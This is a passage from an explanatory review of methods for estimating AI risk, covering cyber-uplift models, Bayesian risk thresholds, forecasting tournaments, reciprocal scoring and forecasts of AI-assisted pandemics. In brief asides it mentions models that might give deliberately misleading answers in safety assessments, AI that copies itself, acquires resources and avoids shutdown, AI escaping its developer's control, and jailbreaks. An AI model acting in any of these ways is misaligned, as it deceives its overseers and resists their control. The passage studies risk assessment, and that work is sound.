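Murray and colleagues deal with this by asking experts for the probability of each step if the previous one has succeeded. In the example without AI, the right answers are 50%, 52% and 75%, which multiply to 19.6%. As with Carlsmith's chain, the method works only if experts raise the later probabilities enough to account for success at the earlier steps.

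The models also leave out some links between the other factors. For example, if AI made attacks succeed more often, more criminals would probably try them, but Murray and colleagues do not model that connection explicitly.

### Results of the nine models

Murray and colleagues estimated the losses caused by attackers using the best AI systems of October 2025, and by attackers using a system that could do every task in both benchmarks. The 2025 systems raised expected losses above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in phishing by amateurs. Expected losses were even higher with the system that could do every task.

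In some scenarios, the uplift came mainly from AI bringing in more attackers, while in others it came mainly from a higher success rate or greater damage. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest source. Attackers' skill had no clear relation to how much AI helped them. The team found no clear sign that AI would let criminals move on to bigger victims in ransomware attacks, and mixed signs in attacks on infrastructure.

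In the remaining two scenarios, espionage by top states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the 2025 systems appeared to reduce expected losses. The method may partly explain this. Nine human experts had worked on one scenario, but finding enough people for the rest would have been slow and expensive, so the team prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to estimate uplift as five different security specialists. Its responses included arguments that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But its ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline, which cut off the long upper tail and lowered the average even where the best guess had hardly moved.

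Small-business ransomware is the only scenario that both humans and Claude estimated. Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities such as the number of attackers, Claude's estimates were up to 70% lower. Some of the humans' estimates of the increase in total losses were more than ten times Claude's. Gaps in individual factors can multiply to produce such a difference. For example, if Claude's figures for attackers, attempts and damage were each 54% lower than the humans', its total would be about a tenth of theirs.

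The human experts became less certain as they considered more capable AI, which seems sensible for systems nobody had yet seen. Claude's uncertainty showed no such pattern. Claude also sometimes estimated less uplift from an AI system that could do harder tasks, even though Claude's instructions made clear that this system could do the easier ones too.

The human estimates also had problems. One expert's figure for AI-assisted attacks was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every difficulty level. The team also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts gave unusual estimates but showed little doubt about them.

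Murray and colleagues' results are scenario projections that assume attackers can get around any safeguards in the AI system and defenders do not improve their protection in response. They made the second assumption because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders do. They warn readers not to treat the results as forecasts of real risk or base decisions on the exact figures.

These assumptions make the projections hard to check against later events. Suppose the worked example with independent steps is correct, but companies respond by cutting the success rate of step 3 from 60% to 20%. Losses would then be $19.8 million, almost the same as without AI. Murray and colleagues say that if a model projected a tenfold increase in damage and damage did not increase, that would be significant evidence against the model. This holds only if defences and access to AI stayed roughly as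 the model assumed.

### Adding defences and thresholds

Several AI companies have published thresholds for cyber risk, such as a level of hacking ability at which they will add safeguards. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, argue that many of these thresholds rely on undefined words such as "meaningful" and class any system below the threshold as safe. A few are more precise. Magic's refers to a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks, and an early version of OpenAI's framework proposed a doubling of attackers' productivity, a threshold OpenAI later dropped.

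Jackson and colleagues would base thresholds on probabilities calculated with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect variables that influence one another and each variable has a table of probabilities. SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but each is mainly a chain of attack steps and is designed to calculate one number, the expected loss. Jackson and colleagues propose a wider network that includes defensive measures as variables and gives the probability of crossing a threshold.

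In an invented example, the threshold is $1 billion in annual losses, an AI system has a 30% chance of being highly capable at hacking, and the country's defences are equally likely to be strong or weak.

| AI capability | Defences | Chance that losses exceed $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| High | Weak | 60% |
| High | Strong | 20% |
| Low | Weak | 10% |
| Low | Strong | 5% |

Before anyone tests the system, the chance that losses exceed $1 billion is about 17%. If tests show that the system is highly capable, the chance rises to 40%. If an audit then finds that defences are strong, it falls to 20%. A regulator that restricts any system with more than a 25% chance would restrict this one after the tests and lift the restriction after the audit. Under a rule based on capability alone, the audit would make no difference. The network can also be used to infer capability from losses. If losses exceeded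 $1 billion and nobody had tested the system, the chance that it was highly capable would rise from 30% to 70%.

The probabilities in the table must assume that the regulator imposes no restrictions. Otherwise the forecast could be self-defeating.

Where data are scarce, Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a small set of observations, with a larger set for a more confident expert. An estimate of 30% with a weight of ten would count as three successes in ten attempts. If real data then showed 12 successes in 20, the combined estimate would be 15 in 30, or 50%. If the expert's confidence had led to a weight of 100, the same data would move the estimate only to 35%. Setting weights by confidence is risky because, as Murray and colleagues found, some experts remain confident when they are far from the group.

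Larger networks also need many more estimates. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, one for each combination of causes. With ten causes it needs 1,024.

### When attackers and defenders adapt to each other

A network that includes defences still leaves out how attackers and defenders respond to each other. Suppose criminals can use method A or method B, and a bank can guard against only one at a time. The bank guards against whichever method the criminals are using, and the criminals use whichever method the bank leaves unguarded. Each choice depends on the other, so a diagram would need arrows in both directions between the criminals and the bank.

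A standard Bayesian network cannot contain such a loop, because it computes the probability of each variable from its causes, and so needs an order in which causes come before effects. Here neither the criminals' choice nor the bank's comes first. No fixed pair of choices satisfies both rules either, because if the criminals use A, the bank guards against A, and the criminals then switch to B. The same problem arises with the government that imposes controls only after a high enough forecast.

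Modellers can remove the loop by giving each variable a separate version for each period. The criminals use A in January, the bank guards against A in February, and the criminals switch to B in March. All the arrows now point forward in time. Jackson and colleagues consider this feasible but warn that it adds many parameters and much uncertainty. Five parameters have ten possible correlations between pairs, but following them every month for a year would give 60 parameters and 1,770 possible correlations. Modellers can cut these numbers by assuming that people respond in the same way every month, but AI may change how fast they respond.

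It is simpler to keep the model static and rebuild it often. Rebuilding mainly takes experts' time, since one of SaferAI's models can require up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and cybersecurity. Each new version would also describe only the situation at the time the experts built it. It could include the bank's latest defences, but it would not predict how the criminals would respond to them.

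Agent-based simulation represents attackers and defenders as separate decision-makers that follow rules. For example, a simulated gang might abandon a method after ten failures, while a simulated company buys better protection after a neighbour suffers an attack. Researchers run the simulation many times to see what patterns emerge. This method can represent adaptation directly, but researchers have to supply the rules, and those of real gangs are not public. A small change in how quickly the gang gives up might affect the results more than any change in the AI system's ability. Experts at a workshop that Jackson and colleagues held worried that the field has too few resources to keep any of these models up to date.

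### Checking a model before a catastrophe

Twenty-two specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance took part in the workshop, and Jackson and colleagues later published an account of it. They came from the SaferAI and Bayesian network projects, so they were partly assessing their own methods. They concede that nobody can fully check a model of catastrophic AI risk against outcomes, but discuss several partial checks.

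The usual check is backtesting, which means comparing a model's results with past events. For cybercrime, this could show whether the model gets the number of ordinary attacks and the resulting losses roughly right. But reports of the damage vary widely, and victims often don't report attacks. Databases of software flaws usually do not record whether an attacker used AI. As more criminals use AI, researchers will also find it harder to learn how often attacks succeed without it, which they need to know for comparison. Even a model that fits past data could be wrong about future AI systems.

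Sensitivity analysis shows which uncertain inputs matter most. The modeller changes one input at a time and sees how much the result changes. In the worked example, every factor multiplies the others, so a 10% change in any of them changes the losses by 10%, and the inputs that matter most are the ones experts know least about. If their estimates for a step range from 50% to 70%, the highest estimate gives losses 1.4 times as large as the lowest does. If their estimates of the number of attackers range from 60 to 600, the highest gives losses ten times as large, so better data on attackers would be more useful. Murray and colleagues did a related analysis of their nine models and found that no single factor explained most of the uncertainty. Sensitivity analysis cannot reveal a factor that the modeller left out, such as better defences.

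Modellers can also check whether different experts' estimates rank the factors in the same order. Murray and colleagues measure each factor's contribution with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total fairly among its causes. In models that multiply their factors, a factor's share of the uplift depends on the logarithm of its increase. In the worked example with independent steps, the higher success rate accounts for 54% of the uplift, the extra attempts 20%, the extra attackers 17%, and the greater damage 9%. If several groups of experts put the success rate first, companies have a better reason to focus on stopping attacks, even if the groups disagree about total losses. But the groups could agree on a wrong ranking if they share a mistaken belief.

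Partial validation is more demanding because it tests part of a model against new evidence. Researchers could give some novices an AI system, have others work without it, and compare how many in each group complete a step on a practice network. Researchers use similar trials in wet labs to study biological risks. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before such trials so that nobody can adjust a model to fit the results.

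Such trials can be expensive even for one step. Researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. No realistic trial could recruit a state's best spies, either. If the results matched the model's estimate, they would support it for that step with that AI system, but they would be little evidence of how many criminals would attempt the attack or how the steps combine.

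Some of the models' results could be observed in the real world. One of Murray and colleagues' models projects a substantial rise in ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI systems can do all the BountyBench tasks, and they think the rise would be large enough for security companies to notice. But AI systems, criminal methods and defences will all change at the same time, so even a clear rise might have other causes.

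For this reason, the most useful of the workshop's proposals may be to record each model's assumptions, the evidence for them and how confident the modellers are in them. Researchers could then use new data on attacks, defences or the use of AI to find assumptions that no longer hold. Most participants thought that modellers should update a model when such changes occur, not only on a fixed schedule. A record cannot show that an assumption was right originally. But if a model projected that losses would triple and they stayed flat, researchers could rerun it with the actual defences. If it still projected that losses would triple, better defences would not explain the error.

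Participants also disliked relying on a single model and suggested comparing several, as epidemiologists do. They thought many current models give a lower bound on risk because they cover only some of the possible attacks. Leaving out attacks does lower the estimate of total risk, but SaferAI also assumes that defenders will not respond, which raises the estimate for each scenario. It is not possible to tell from the models alone which effect is larger.

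### Using language models to assess AI risk

One objection to SaferAI's use of Claude is that it relies on an AI system to assess how dangerous AI systems are, a problem Jackson and colleagues call epistemic circularity. If language models tend to underestimate what AI can do, their estimates of the risk will also be too low. More capable models might also recognise that they are being used in a safety assessment and deliberately give misleading answers.

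Such a bias would explain Claude's low estimates for ransomware, but the estimates don't prove that it exists. In an earlier comparison, the language model's responses expressed doubt that doing well on Cybench's competition puzzles would translate into success in real attacks. That doubt is reasonable, and human experts may have overestimated the effect. The true figure is unknown, so neither the model's estimates nor the experts' can be checked against it.

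In tests by SaferAI's team, its language-model estimators could judge which Cybench tasks were harder and generally gave higher estimates for more capable AI. Their estimates also changed sensibly when the team varied the attacker's skill or the target's defences. Their answers and reasoning were close to those of one of the two groups of human experts the team compared them with. These results show that the estimates follow a coherent pattern, but a consistently biased estimator could pass the same tests.

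Jackson and colleagues argue that the circularity objection does not justify giving up on language models, because too few qualified people are available to make thousands of estimates. They recommend combining the models' estimates with human judgement and checking them against outside evidence. This is a good answer if the outside evidence exists. SaferAI had one specialist review all of Claude's figures, which can catch absurd values but is unlikely to catch a moderate bias across all of them. A stronger test would be to ask both language models and human experts to predict the results of new uplift trials before publication.

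## Tournaments and surveys on AI catastrophe

Building a causal model can take specialists weeks for each scenario. It is simpler to ask many well-informed people for the overall probability of a catastrophe and combine their answers. Surveys do this with a questionnaire. Tournaments also give participants time to research and argue, and offer prizes for accuracy.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest tournament on threats to humanity, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. The institute's researchers include Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose earlier tournaments identified the first superforecasters. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Thirty-two of the experts worked on AI, and the others on nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or long-run risks in general. Over four stages, participants forecast alone, discussed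 the questions in teams and exchanged arguments with the other group, revising their forecasts throughout. They made their last revisions a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### What the two groups predicted

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for the risk from AI:

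| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts' probabilities for 2100 are about six times the superforecasters' for an AI catastrophe and eight times for extinction from AI. The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by then, almost twice the chance they gave AI, but thought nuclear weapons only a fifth as likely as AI to cause extinction.

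Different views about when powerful AI will arrive explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour, or would change the world as profoundly. On that assumption, the superforecasters who answered put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1%, up from 0.225%, and the experts put it at 6%, up from 2%. As with Carlsmith's premises, the superforecasters could accept that the technology would arrive and still doubt that it would lead to disaster. Participants with low estimates argued that an AI system would struggle to kill everyone, including millions of people in remote places, and that people would defend themselves. Those with high estimates replied that it would have many possible methods and might need to succeed only once.

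When the organisers asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, each group still gave AI the largest share.

The organisers hoped to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction and arrive at estimates that both could accept, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. But four months of discussion barely changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were. Some participants have given more mundane reasons for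 the lack of agreement, saying that people's effort was flagging after months of work by the time the two groups met, and that written comment threads were a poor way to discuss such complicated questions.

The experts were also not a representative sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many members of that movement regard AI as a major threat.

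Ordinary surveys have different weaknesses. AI Impacts, a research group, polls machine-learning researchers every few years, but survey respondents are usually not rewarded for accuracy or required to defend their answers in detail. Their answers can also depend heavily on the wording. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower if the question asked for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, than if it asked for a percentage. The wording probably affects experts and superforecasters less, but even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between the two groups' estimates.

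### Scoring forecasts before the outcome

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for questions about dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring*. Forecasters earn scores for how closely they predict the median forecast of another group of skilled forecasters, so the organisers can calculate the scores as soon as everyone has answered.

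Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the logic using a Schelling point, an answer people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. If everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer becomes the Schelling point.

Other answers can be stable too. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century. They can answer zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three agree. If each expects the others to answer zero, none of them gains by doing any work. But suppose Anna always does the modelling, and Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group does. If they also expect everyone who does it to reach the same figure, their best choice is to do it as well.

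In a more general version, a forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize with weight π. She chooses a forecast f to keep the following expected penalty small, where θ is the true value and m is the other forecasters' average:

α(f − θ)² + π(f − m)².

Her best choice is a weighted average of her two expectations:

f = (αE[θ] + πE[m]) / (α + π).

She reports her honest estimate only if she thinks the others are unbiased, because she then expects m to equal θ. If she believes the risk is 10%, expects the others to say 2%, and gives the prize three times as much weight as the truth, she will report (10 + 3 × 2) / 4 = 4%. A larger prize might make her work harder, but it would also pull her answer closer to the consensus.

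As a remedy, Karger and colleagues recommend choosing forecasters with strong records, so that nobody has much reason to expect the others to be biased. They also recommend large teams, because a forecaster might otherwise ignore evidence that she thinks only she has seen. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same evidence, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5%. In the 2022 tournament, participants gave their own forecasts separately from their predictions of other people's, so giving an honest forecast didn't lower their reciprocal score, but the score didn't directly reward it either.

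Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people from an online survey platform. Participants answered ten questions about 30 June, on topics including Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The researchers offered one group $100 prizes for the forecasts closest to the real outcomes, and another group the same prizes for the forecasts closest to those of a superforecaster panel. A control group received prizes by lottery.

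On the main measure of error, the median score was −0.53 for the group with prizes for real outcomes, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. Scores are in standard deviations of the control group's scores, and lower is better. On a second measure, which also counted the range of outcomes each person thought possible, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the group with prizes for real outcomes.

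These results suggest that reciprocal scoring can motivate people about as well as ordinary scoring does. But the outcomes were known in less than a month, and the superforecasters were more accurate than the other groups on the main measure. People who predicted the panel well were therefore likely to predict the outcomes well, so the experiment could not show what happens when the panel is wrong.

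The researchers then used the method on questions that could never be answered directly. Two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters predicted each other's estimates of US Covid-19 deaths under eleven separate policies and two combinations of policies. They had to assume that each policy took effect immediately and that nothing else changed at first. Without this instruction, a forecaster might predict more deaths with a mask mandate than without one, because governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying. The teams' estimates converged, and Karger and colleagues argue that the resulting recommendations hold up well in hindsight. The convergence is weak evidence of accuracy, since the forecasters were trying to match each other.

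In the 2022 tournament, people with higher reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people, put it at 0.24%. If the scores measure skill, this is a reason to prefer the lower estimates. But Hadshar points out that superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community that often discusses forecasts, so their scores may partly reflect how well they know one another.

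Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, treat reciprocal scores as a silver standard and real outcomes as the gold standard. They would trust the scores only where they prove statistically useful, for example by predicting measurable events. Nobody can yet compare the scores with outcomes for forecasts about 2100.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

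The two sides may have failed to agree because they had not understood each other. In April and May 2023, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The eleven sceptics included nine superforecasters. The eleven concerned participants were all experts, whom the institute found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

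Two groups, one concerned about AI risk and one sceptical, estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. By the end, the participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap.

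Many participants did not credit the discussions for the changes they made. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said that policymakers and the public had been paying more attention to AI risk since the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. These three had become more hopeful about how people would respond to the danger.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the results in a podcast interview, *#200 – Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He had hoped to find that the two groups expected different things to happen in the next few years, because events would then show who was right. Participants therefore looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and change people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models,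 or a similar body would conclude that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants' answers implied that settling this question would, on average, narrow the gap of almost 23 percentage points between the groups' estimates by only about one point.

The sceptics thought there was only about a 1% chance that testers would reach this conclusion. If testers did reach it, the sceptics would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group would also change their estimates substantially depending on whether two major powers fought a war lasting at least a year. Karger suggested that this group expected such a war to increase investment in AI and make it more dangerous.

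The groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that within a thousand years AI would cause human extinction, a halving of the population or a severe fall in wellbeing. They also agreed that AI would probably outperform humans in at least 95% of economically important areas by 2100, which the sceptics considered 90% likely and the concerned group 88%.

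Karger concluded that much of the disagreement is about when AI will become dangerous. The thousand-year figures only partly support this, because they cover milder outcomes than the figures for 2100. A sceptic could expect AI to make people miserable without expecting it to kill them all. The two groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of other large mammals.

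### Choosing questions that would change a forecast

Most forecasters will not live to see 2100, so they need to know which earlier events to watch. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to identify such events. Each person gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named plausible events that would substantially change that probability. An event could depend on an earlier one, so the answers formed a branching diagram called a conditional tree.

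The researchers turned these events into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if the event happened and if it did not.

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10%. She would raise this to 25% if an AI system escaped its developer's control and caused serious damage by 2030, and she thinks there is a 20% chance of such an escape. If x is her forecast when no escape happens, her current forecast must equal the average of the two later ones, weighted by their probabilities:

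0.10 = 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × x.

This gives x = 6.25%, so she should become a little less worried if 2030 passes without an escape. The 80% chance of this 3.75-point fall balances the 20% chance of a 15-point rise. If she instead planned to stay at 10%, the average of her possible later forecasts would be 13%, and she should already be forecasting 13% today. By the same rule, she cannot think an escape more than 40% likely, because that case alone would put the total risk above 10%.

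The value of information measures how much an answer is expected to improve a forecast. It takes into account both the size of the possible changes and their probabilities. One simple version uses the Brier score, for which a forecaster at probability p expects a score of p(1 − p). Learning whether the escape happens reduces this expected score by the average squared change in her forecast:

0.20 × (0.25 − 0.10)² + 0.80 × (0.0625 − 0.10)² ≈ 0.0056.

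Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would reduce her expected score by 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. The question about an escape is therefore worth about 6% of perfect information. If she thought an escape only 1% likely, the question would be worth about 0.25%, even though an escape would raise her forecast to 25%. The METR question had little value for the sceptics for the same reason.

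McCaslin and colleagues also report value as a percentage of the maximum. They compared 13 of their questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two popular websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

The most informative question, with a score of 6.3%, was whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths and people would fail to respond effectively. Another informative question, with a score of 3.6%, was whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country would do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year. The best of the popular questions scored 0.28%. The superforecasters generally found questions about concrete harm the most useful. The experts also valued questions about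 whether developers had aligned AI with human intentions.

It makes sense to include the response in the question about deaths. An accident that leads to effective controls might reduce the risk of a later catastrophe, so a forecaster who hears only about the accident may not know whether to raise or lower her estimate.

The scores depend on eight people's quick guesses about how they would change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking, starting in 2030, whether forecasters update as they said they would. The method is also labor-intensive, since it took more than 20 interviews and a great deal of work to write the questions.

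### What the first results showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts from 2022. AI had improved faster than either group expected. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

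| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But all four reflect the same rapid progress in language models, so the ratio is probably closer to that from a single question, which is between 2 and 4 to 1.

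The Olympiad question also shows the weakness of reciprocal scoring. A forecaster who knew that superforecasters would give AI a 2.3% chance of gold could have earned a perfect reciprocal score without knowing anything about mathematics or AI.

Both groups overestimated progress on two climate technologies, so they were not too cautious about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

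Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports. Both did much better than members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, although there was no good evidence that it beat the trend rule.

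The institute found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-run risk. The most accurate participants were about as worried about AI as the least accurate ones.

In November 2025, the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy who make new forecasts roughly every month (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Regular forecasts could show whether experts change their minds when AI systems do better or worse than they expected. But in October 2026 the panel was still less than a year old, which is too short a record for judging its members' views about risks several decades away.

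### Does accuracy carry over to long-run risk?

A good short-run forecasting record requires an ability to weigh evidence and avoid overconfidence, which should also help with longer-run questions. Some evidence suggests that experts can make useful long-term predictions on certain subjects. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, cites a study in which experts achieved a Brier score of 0.07 when predicting slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also argue that forecasters who can see only one to five years ahead, and who revise their estimates quickly, could still help governments adjust their policies in time.

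But some forecasting habits that work in the short run may fail in the long run. Sempere's example is assuming that things will change more slowly than people think, which usually helps with a question about next month but could be disastrous for one about the next 50 years.

Rare events make the problem worse. Suppose a severe pandemic has a 2% chance of happening each year, and one forecaster always says 2% while another always says zero. In each year without a pandemic, the first gets a Brier score of 0.0004 and the second a perfect score of zero. There is a 67% chance that no pandemic will happen for 20 years, in which case the second forecaster will have the better record despite being less realistic. When a pandemic does happen, the first forecaster scores 0.9604 and the second scores 1, a difference that offsets 99 quiet years. Researchers can make this correction after a pandemic,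 but after human extinction nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

Forecasters chosen for their skill also disagree. Sempere belongs to Samotsvety, a forecasting group that expects much more dramatic change from AI than the tournament's superforecasters did. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* guesses that Samotsvety's members have spent longer on the subject and have more technical expertise. The commenter also thinks the disagreement is probably large but hard to measure, because the two groups' forecasts are difficult to compare directly.

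The AI results are a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' views about how fast AI will improve. They are weaker evidence about whether AI will kill people. Even when the superforecasters assumed that AI could replace human labour by 2070, they put the risk of extinction by 2100 at only 1%. Someone who thinks the true figure is closer to the experts' 6% needs evidence about whether developers can control such systems and whether people will respond well to danger, and the results on mathematics and reading provide almost none.

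### What people would do about the danger

The tournament's questions about extinction caused by AI did not specify how governments or companies would respond, so each participant had to guess. Some teams thought regulation would reduce the risk, while others thought it would fail or that AI would advance too quickly. The follow-up survey added a condition about how powerful AI would become, but none about policy.

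Even the outcome in 2100 may provide little evidence about which group forecast better. If AI has not caused extinction by then, that outcome will have been only 1.03 times as likely under the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% as under the experts' 3%. It will also be unclear whether the experts overestimated the danger or underestimated how well people would deal with it.

Sempere notes that a question about the risk if nobody takes precautions has no answer once people take them. Reciprocal scoring lets organisers score the forecasts before anyone acts on them. But if the question doesn't specify how people respond, forecasters must also guess what the other group assumes about that response.

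Organisers can reduce this guesswork by asking for separate forecasts under specific policies, as Karger and colleagues did for Covid-19 and the institute later did for AI-assisted pandemics.

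## Forecasts of AI-assisted pandemics and the trials that test them

For its study of AI-assisted pandemics, published in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. They estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also estimated how this probability would change if language models reached certain abilities by early 2026, or if companies and governments adopted certain safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts:

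| Condition | Risk of an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None stated | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of practical knowledge | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

One safeguard was protecting AI models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The institute also describes this safeguard as including a ban on publishing the parameters of leading models, since anyone who can download a model can try to remove its protections. The other safeguard was a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders.

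The experts' 0.4% forecast with safeguards assumed that half of non-experts could make influenza virus. Their forecast without safeguards on the same assumption was 1.25%, so they expected safeguards to remove about nine-tenths of the increase above the baseline. The abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, mentions the 0.4% soon after the 1.5%, so readers could easily mistake the difference between those two figures for the effect of safeguards.

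### The virology test

The test in the second row is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 hard questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, developed it. About three dozen leading virologists averaged 22% on the portions they answered, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

Most participants in the institute's study thought AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists until after 2030. But by April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model already did.

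This result shows that the forecast date for AI reaching the trigger was about five years too late. It does not test the forecast that the risk would then be 1.5%, which could still be accurate even though the date was wrong.

The early result should still have changed the experts' overall forecast. As with the AI escape in the previous section, a consistent forecaster who gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% if the trigger happens must think the trigger is at most 20% likely, though this limit may not hold for a group's median forecasts. Once the trigger has happened, that forecaster should move from 0.3% to 1.5% if they have learned nothing else.

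A later survey suggests that forecasters did not make this change. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey that the institute ran no earlier than August 2025, months after o3's result. The median forecast of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, although this survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The participants were different, and some may not have known about o3. Others may have decided that the test mattered less than the experts in the first study had assumed.

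There are good reasons to doubt that a high score means a large increase in risk. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives one AI model's results on the test, describes it as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. People may also fail to get that knowledge out of the model. The Hindustan Times reports that recent models score 55% to 61% on their own, but novices using language models score 28%.

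The experts may also have imagined the test result arriving in the 2030s, when AI would be better at many other things too. Their 1.5% estimate would then partly reflect those other abilities, which o3 might not have had.

### A trial with real laboratory work

In a partial validation, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model helps beginners do laboratory work. The virology test leaves out this link between knowledge and risk.

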